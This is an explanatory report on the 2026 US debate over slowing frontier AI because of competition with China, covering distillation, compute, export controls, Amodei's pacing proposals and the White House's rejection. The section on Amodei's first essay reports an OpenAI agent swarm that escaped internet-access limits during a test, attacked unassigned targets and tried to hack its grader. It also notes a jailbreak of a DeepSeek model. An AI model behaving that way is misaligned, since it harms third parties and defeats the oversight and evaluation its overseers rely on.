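# US reluctance to slow AI development because of China, and how quickly US advances reach Chinese models

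## What is the argument about slowing AI and China?

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The term covers whichever models lead at a given date, and most of them drop out of the group within a year or so. In 2026 the heads of several leading US developers asked for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, by company choice, law or international agreement. The White House refused, arguing mainly that the United States must stay ahead of China.

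Opponents of pacing say that if the US slowed down, Chinese developers would continue at their own speed and, after some months, have the best AI in the world. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. His remark comes from a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

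The reply is that Chinese models advance largely by learning from American ones, so a US slowdown would slow China too. Some experts, according to the Hindustan Times, compare Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does.

### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has a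 broad store of information but does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training makes a base model useful. Developers train the model further on worked examples of good answers, then have it learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem or a piece of code that a program can check, and receives a reward when it succeeds. Each reward shifts the parameters toward whatever produced the success. Developers also train many current models to write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This chain of thought has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

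Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same internet text, so neither side has much to copy from the other at that stage. Post-training gives Chinese developers more to copy, because the skills that a US company instills through long and costly trial and error show up in the answers its model gives to customers.

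A competitor can collect those answers and use them to train its own model. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. The trained model acquires some of the stronger model's skills for a fraction of what they cost to develop. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distill American models in violation of the owners' terms of service, not over the common and accepted practice of companies distilling their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

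Both stages of training use compute, the computing power needed to develop, train and run AI models. More compute leads to better models because it lets a developer train a larger model, give it more practice in reinforcement learning, and run more experiments before committing to an expensive final run. Most of the compute that AI companies pay for goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Running a model for customers also takes compute, and those customers help pay for the next model.

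However, compute has diminishing returns. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each further step in capability requires a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A company with ten times its rival's compute therefore has a lead in time, not a model ten times as good. For the same reason, a developer that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. This is partly why some people think pacing would set developers back less than it sounds.

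### Who the developers are

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six Chinese companies as the most notable. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are internet giants with several businesses besides AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) are much younger and smaller. DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from its founder's hedge fund.

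The difference in revenue is large. The table shows annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) in the summer of 2026. The figures are estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group or disclosures by the companies, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

| Developer | Best-known models or product | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
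| Anthropic | Claude | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | GPT, ChatGPT | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | Doubao | about $4 billion |
| Alibaba | Qwen | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, Hailuo | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

These numbers are rough. Estimates for DeepSeek run up to about $1 billion, and the entries for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access rather than all their AI revenue. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Zhipu's annualized revenue was only $74 million in January 2026. Such growth has not yet made the companies financially secure. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted net loss of $250 million, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on the Hong Kong-listed company's published accounts.

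The United States also leads in AI investment, though by less. Rhodium puts Chinese companies' 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at about $139 billion, against some $800 billion of data-center investment in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two categories may not match exactly. State funds and related bodies supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI this year, and state-backed investors supplied 47% of it in chips and servers. Chinese developers therefore do not depend on customers alone for funding.

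Chinese AI companies cannot buy all the chips they want because US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since December 2024 US rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours, whose presenter favors slowing AI, describes these restrictions and says American chips will still account for about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent time on them in data centers abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this renting by requiring a license from anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center that serves Chinese companies on a large scale,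 according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The size of the US advantage in compute depends on what is counted. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading US developers have roughly 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, even after including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the advantage at about nine to one, but at only about 3.5 to one between a single leading US company and a single Chinese counterpart. The gap is wider than that for Chinese start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

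Chinese companies have produced good models despite the export controls, and some critics conclude that the controls have failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues instead that the controls raise costs without blocking development completely, and that they constrain the whole industry more than any single training run. A company short of chips can still gather enough to train one strong model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for customers. Late in 2026, Zhipu was reportedly delaying releases for lack of advanced chips, while DeepSeek was trying to switch to chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

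The companies also differ in how they release their models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access through subscriptions and software interfaces (APIs). Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. This helps the models spread quickly. For example, the American programming company Cursor built one of its products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it did not mention this at first. But developers cannot recall a model once they have published it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

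Releasing a model openly also costs its developer income. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu began selling access to its model GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and published the weights at the same time. A day later 12 other firms were selling access to it, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22% in twenty days, according to Epoch AI research reported by the financial journalist 张雅琦 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. However, the division between open Chinese models and closed American ones is not fixed. Meta long championed open models and then drew back, and Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was leaning toward closed releases.

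### What the public debate runs together

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His claim that every month counts is a prediction about how China would respond if the United States slowed down, and it doesn't follow from the measured size of the lead.

China's lag behind the US in AI can be measured as the number of months since the US first had a model as good as China's best model today. Most estimates are around half a year, and ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's average of about seven months as its baseline. People disagree about how to measure the lag, but the differences are too small to explain the dispute over slowing AI development.

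It is harder to settle why China is not further behind. The Institute for Progress calculates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly double the lead Epoch AI observes. One possible explanation is following, in the broad sense of everything a later developer gains from an earlier one's work, including distillation, published ideas, hired staff, cheaper training data and theft. Another is China's own ability. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, played down distillation when Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July. She told DW that much of the model's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources (*US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026). Both explanations can be true, so what matters is how much each contributes.

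The effect of a US slowdown would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, not only on how far behind China is. If China were seven months behind and US developers stopped improving their models for a year, Chinese developers would catch up after seven months and finish the year five months ahead, provided their progress owed nothing to American models. If it depended entirely on American models, they would approach the level of the last one and stall there, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from and cannot directly push the frontier forward. The reality is somewhere between these two cases, and Epoch AI notes that a company that has caught up by copying is better placed to move ahead with an idea of its own.

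Supporters of pacing disagree on this point. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the most prominent of them, accepts much of his opponents' premise. He wrote in September that if the democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead, so he wants to make the lead as large as possible first. ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead. Parrack thinks the few months' lead in research is the wrong thing to protect, because the lasting American advantage is in compute, and a country can limit how much of its compute goes into building stronger models while keeping its chips and still using its existing models.

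## Why does Washington describe AI as a race with China?

The Trump administration committed to winning an AI race well before the heads of US companies asked to pace AI development. At first it talked about American dominance in general terms. The more specific claim that a delay of a few months could give China the lead grew out of two Chinese releases and David Sacks's arguments based on the size of the US lead.

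### From dominance to "every month counts"

In January 2025, days after returning to office, President Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", though it does not mention China. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, which Trump had revoked, and to undo whatever stood in the way of the new policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

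DeepSeek gave the policy an obvious rival that same month. The company had released two models, V3 and R1, that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the price. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell almost 17%, as Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, and no company had ever lost so much value in one day. Investors feared that Nvidia's sales would suffer because good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. The crash is therefore poor evidence of where China stood in AI.

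Trump's reaction was fairly relaxed. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*), but he also called cheaper methods "a positive" and hoped US companies would find the same solution instead of spending billions. Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said on television that R1 was about as good as an OpenAI model from four months earlier and that the US was three to six months ahead (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*).

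By July 2025, the White House was officially describing AI as a race. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is titled "Winning the Race", and Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits, and that the US had to win "just like we won the space race". The comparison is awkward because the introduction names no AI equivalent of the moon landing. The three officials firmly concluded from the race that government should remove regulations that slow private companies down.

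Sacks's remark that every month counts was part of this argument about regulation. He made it on June 8, 2026, after leaving the czar's post, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Trump had just signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models. Some people wanted to go further and create an "FDA for AI", which would approve models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Sacks said the US could lose the race if it created such an agency, because it was only six to nine months ahead.

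Sacks's estimate of the lead had grown since early 2025, but his advice had stayed the same. Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported an earlier speech in which he put the lead at three to six months and likewise warned against too much regulation. He could fairly answer that either lead is short enough to lose. Even so, it is hard to tell from his statements how large a lead would have changed his mind.

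### The reaction to Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a blind test of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* that America's commanding lead "is gone". Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model. The US and British governments later jointly assessed K3 as about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

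The day after Kimi K3's release, Sacks wrote that the US was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks was no longer AI czar but co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers.

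Other officials blamed Moonshot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on July 21 that the US could sanction foreign companies that steal American technology. A day later, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips. The Straits Times took this to imply a way around US export controls (*White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Moonshot had not publicly responded by the following day, and some experts doubted that Fable could have been K3's main source because the two models came out so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

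These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If Moonshot built K3 with American chips and the outputs of American models, then American safety rules did not cause its success, and a faster US industry would have given it better models to copy. Advance approval was also still a proposal in July 2026, so it could not yet have slowed anyone down. Sacks's warning makes more sense as a forecast that future rules would bind US developers but not Chinese ones, as any domestic law would. K3 does not show how much ground the US would lose as a result.

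### What would count as winning?

The Action Plan calls for American leadership in models, applications, military use, exports and standards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, lists four fronts: the best models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line. The harm from a six-month delay, for example, would depend greatly on which of these goals the United States cares about.

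If winning means having the best model, which is how Sacks measures the race, the delay could use up most of the US lead of about seven months, assuming Chinese developers kept up their pace. But a country that loses first place on a test can regain it with its next release, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already building stronger systems when K3 came out. Losing the lead is therefore serious only if the other side does something with lasting effects while it is ahead.

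Even a short lead might matter a great deal in military and intelligence work when a powerful new capability arrives. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used its lead to break into American infrastructure.

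Many other military uses do not require the best model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and DeepSeek's newest model in April was about eight months behind the leading American systems. The US military also needs models it can rely on. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA) says that technologists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Time spent on that problem would help the armed forces, even if it delayed the next model.

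Adoption depends heavily on price and convenience. K3 cost about 40% less than the American model it narrowly beat in a broader ranking of text answers, and customers could soon run it on their own machines. In the United States, according to the White House plan, slow uptake by large organizations is a bigger obstacle than any shortage of good models. If US companies paused work on stronger models, they could still sell today's models, so they would probably lose few customers in the first few months. The losses would grow over time, since Anthropic is probably right that better models attract more users.

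Technical standards depend even less on how soon a model is trained. The Action Plan predicts that standards will follow from adoption, and it criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Training the next model six months sooner would do little to counter those efforts.

A lead of months matters most if AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI. Each model would then help build the next one faster, and a small lead could grow into a very large one. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as models do more of the research. But the research would still need compute for experiments, and Chinese developers have much less of it. Sacks's claim would be closest to the truth in this scenario, but only if China could run the loop about as fast as the US.

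### The security case for a long lead

Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026, four months before its chief executive called for pacing. The company has a commercial interest in the paper's advice, since tighter chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back its competitors. Still, the paper's security argument is more detailed than any the administration has made publicly.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI could free authoritarian governments from their historical need for many people to watch and punish everyone else. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and says that frontier AI would make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy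 some new capabilities within weeks of getting them. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI might spread to other technologies that matter for security.

Anthropic also argues that when the two sides are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers already publish less about safety, and only 3 of the top 13 had released any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's AI testing center used a common technique for getting around safeguards on one version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

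The evidence about China's intentions is strong, but much of it concerns how the Chinese state uses AI it already has. An American lead at the frontier would affect later, more powerful systems but would not take away the existing ones.

The paper's two scenarios show how large a lead Anthropic has in mind. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the gap is growing, so China doesn't match a model released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad.

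This makes the bad scenario look a lot like 2026, when Anthropic said the US lead was "at least several months". Merely refusing to slow down would leave the United States about where it is. To reach the longer lead, Anthropic proposes closing the loopholes in chip controls, stopping unauthorized distillation and promoting American AI abroad, none of which requires US developers to build stronger models faster. In June 2026 the company also proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Anthropic and Sacks agree that the United States must stay ahead but disagree about whether safety rules would stop it from doing so.

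### How far ahead is far enough?

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the American lead would have to be before they felt comfortable with pacing. Nobody had a clear answer, but she concluded from the policies they favored that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

Qian thinks the worry persists because people look beyond tests of model capability, where China is consistently behind, to areas where it seems strong, such as talent. Prominent researchers have returned from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But she cites research that tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. These figures are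 good evidence against a mass return, but weaker evidence about people who never left China, and DeepSeek has done well with talent trained there.

Electricity is a similar case. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Chinese developers also have less data than people often assume because of the country's surveillance system. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and companies have little reason to share data with each other. Post-training also needs specialized data, which raw records of people's behavior do not provide.

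Qian also objects to the idea that China's strength in adoption makes the frontier lead too valuable to risk. Adoption and frontier capability are different contests, and doing well in one does not mean a developer is about to win the other. She says people in Washington mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to regulate.

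Defenders of the race framing can reasonably reply that Qian is mostly writing about the period of a slowdown, and that conditions could change over several years. For example, cheap electricity would matter much more if Chinese manufacturers learned to make enough good chips. Tests can also miss abilities that matter in war or espionage, and a government planning for national security has reason to allow for surprises.

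In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview by Froman (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes a more direct case for getting ahead first. He argues that as long as China is close, a president will find it very hard to impose rules that shrink the US lead, and that it might be unwise to try. He also expects Chinese developers to believe they can catch up and to cut corners on safety to do it. A much larger lead, he says, would ease both problems and give the US time to write good regulations. He wants to gain that lead by cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power.

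This explains why a larger lead would be useful, but McGuire doesn't say how large it should be before regulation begins. Anthropic says the US might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but doesn't estimate how much time safety testing or regulation would take. Without such an estimate, a government with a one-year lead could use the same argument to wait for a two-year lead. Qian's criticism therefore still applies even if the danger from China is real.

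### How China describes the competition

Chinese officials reject the idea of a race, at least in public. President Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development in July 2026. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI that benefits everyone. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Qi that Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". The Chinese government has also rejected US accusations of theft and attributed China's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation.

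Chinese state media still compare the two countries' progress. The Global Times article that quotes Zhou also reports that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models has narrowed to 2.7%, and that the two countries have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. It presents American calls for a slowdown as a sign of anxiety about this. An official newspaper has an interest in telling the story that way, much as American companies seeking protection have an interest in stressing the Chinese threat.

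Chinese developers also measure themselves against American ones. Moonshot presented K3 as comparable to the best US models, a claim any challenger would make. According to Anthropic, executives at top Chinese AI companies have said they fear that China will fall further behind because it lacks compute. This suggests that they do not expect to overtake the US soon.

Beijing's best-known AI policy, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. This policy and the military's plans put China in competition with the United States over AI adoption and defense, however its diplomats describe the relationship. The policy and plans are weaker evidence that Beijing is rushing to build self-improving AI first, which is the contest where a few months would matter most.

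Some Americans doubt that the two countries should treat AI as a race. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wants the US to consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war with no clear winners. Sacks himself saw room for limited talks. Before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Sacks said that neither country wanted "rogue actors" to use AI for dangerous purposes and that they might agree on cyber standards, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He also cited as a precedent Biden and Xi's agreement in late 2024 to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems.

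## What were the calls for restraint, and how did the White House answer?

The calls for restraint began with employees of AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. By mid-September more than 1,000 people at AI companies had called for more government regulation, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

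Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the letter's phrase in an essay. Several of his rivals backed him, turning what had been an employee protest into a request from industry leaders.

### What Amodei asked for in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cybersecurity test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got past the restrictions on their internet access and attacked targets nobody had assigned them. They also tried to hack the program grading them.

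The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei knows the systems well, but outsiders can't easily check his forecast.

He defined pacing narrowly. Companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

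1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks safety practices and training methods as well as finished models, and it reports incidents. Amodei compares this with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
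3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support. He was probably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

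Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei saw little sense in them then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can act on their own, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can now study these dangers. Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

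Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but on the condition that the democracies not slow down by more than their lead over China. The current lead would probably not cover even one year, so he needs a longer lead or a slowdown in China as well. His plan therefore depends on the talks with Beijing, as well as on the chip controls and the measures against distillation that Anthropic proposed in May. He backed both measures again in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

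### How far his rivals agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company had been discussing it for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also expressed support, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed.

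Altman accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses AI warnings, says regulations will benefit China*). He wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy. It adds that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. The only measure that both OpenAI and Anthropic promised was the use of outside evaluators, which need not slow a company down much. None of the companies had yet accepted a shared limit on speed, the part of the plan that would burden them most.

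Not everyone in the industry agreed, even in general terms. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that faster AI development requires, dismissed the risks as overblown.

### The proposals of November 30

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The details are stricter than anything he had asked for in September.

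InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal that would require companies to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain thresholds without matching progress on safeguards. Federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could set stricter ones. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused.

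The most concrete rule would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones. This would directly limit recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next. With a 90-day wait, that cycle could repeat only about four times a year, however fast AI made the research itself, though developers could still make large gains in each cycle.

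Anthropic also announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better against theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were due to follow. The company also planned to test a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

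Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The delay does put Anthropic at some disadvantage if its competitors keep going, but it is much shorter than the year or two he hoped pacing would provide.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Some critics think he asks for far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the safety standards that Anthropic holds up as a model "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He acknowledges that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum.

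Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Amodei wants developers to move more slowly and prove that each step is safe, whereas a limit on capability would apply even to a system that had passed every test. Such a limit would also be harder to reconcile with a race, because a leading country can delay somewhat without losing its lead, but if it stops at a ceiling, a rival that keeps going will eventually pass it.

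### What the White House and its allies said

In August, a month before Amodei's first essay, the president's former AI czar, David Sacks, attacked a milder plan for a body that would test and approve models before release. He attributed the plan to Amodei and Hassabis, and said its supporters compared the body to FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and said the line for tests would slow companies down horribly. He said that China would win and that the result would be regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out rivals. The remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article openly hostile to Anthropic.

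President Trump answered Amodei on September 13, during a visit to Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he added, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen. But he accepted that some regulation was necessary and said the government could impose limits, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, a Spanish-language report. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported that he insisted he was not downplaying the risk.

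Sacks replied the same day. He wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they could face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks is right that a company can delay its own model without permission, as Anthropic later did. But his answer omits the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would agree on limits together. If antitrust law prevents such an agreement, they need permission, and Sacks's reply amounts to a refusal to help them get it. A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to one that does not, which is why Amodei wanted coordination.

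House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, also cited China but took a softer line on CNN, saying there was no need for everyone to panic. He objected to rushed regulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and wanted to meet with industry leaders to agree on safeguards.

The harshest replies came on Monday, September 14. Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that only China was happy about it. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and claimed his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. Later he called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles.

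Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason the same day. He found it odd that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse." He did not mention China in the remarks that The New Republic quotes.

The administration may have been less united than these statements suggest. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described a quiet split over whether to rein in AI. The account is second-hand, and any split did not change what the president said in public.

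On September 26, after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". He told reporters that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead. He said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that some people thought it was two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

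On November 19, Trump also rejected international rules on AI. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

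The White House does not appear to have answered the two November 30 essays in the first days after publication. On December 2, InfoCom contrasted Amodei's proposals with Trump's earlier arguments, including his warning that strict rules could let China close the gap.

### What the government did

Trump rejected outside control of AI, but his administration had already imposed it once. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because the United States has no safety law written for AI. The ban addressed a specific danger in two models and was not a general slowdown, but it shows that the administration would hold back a leading US developer when it saw a security risk, even if that hurt the US in the race with China.

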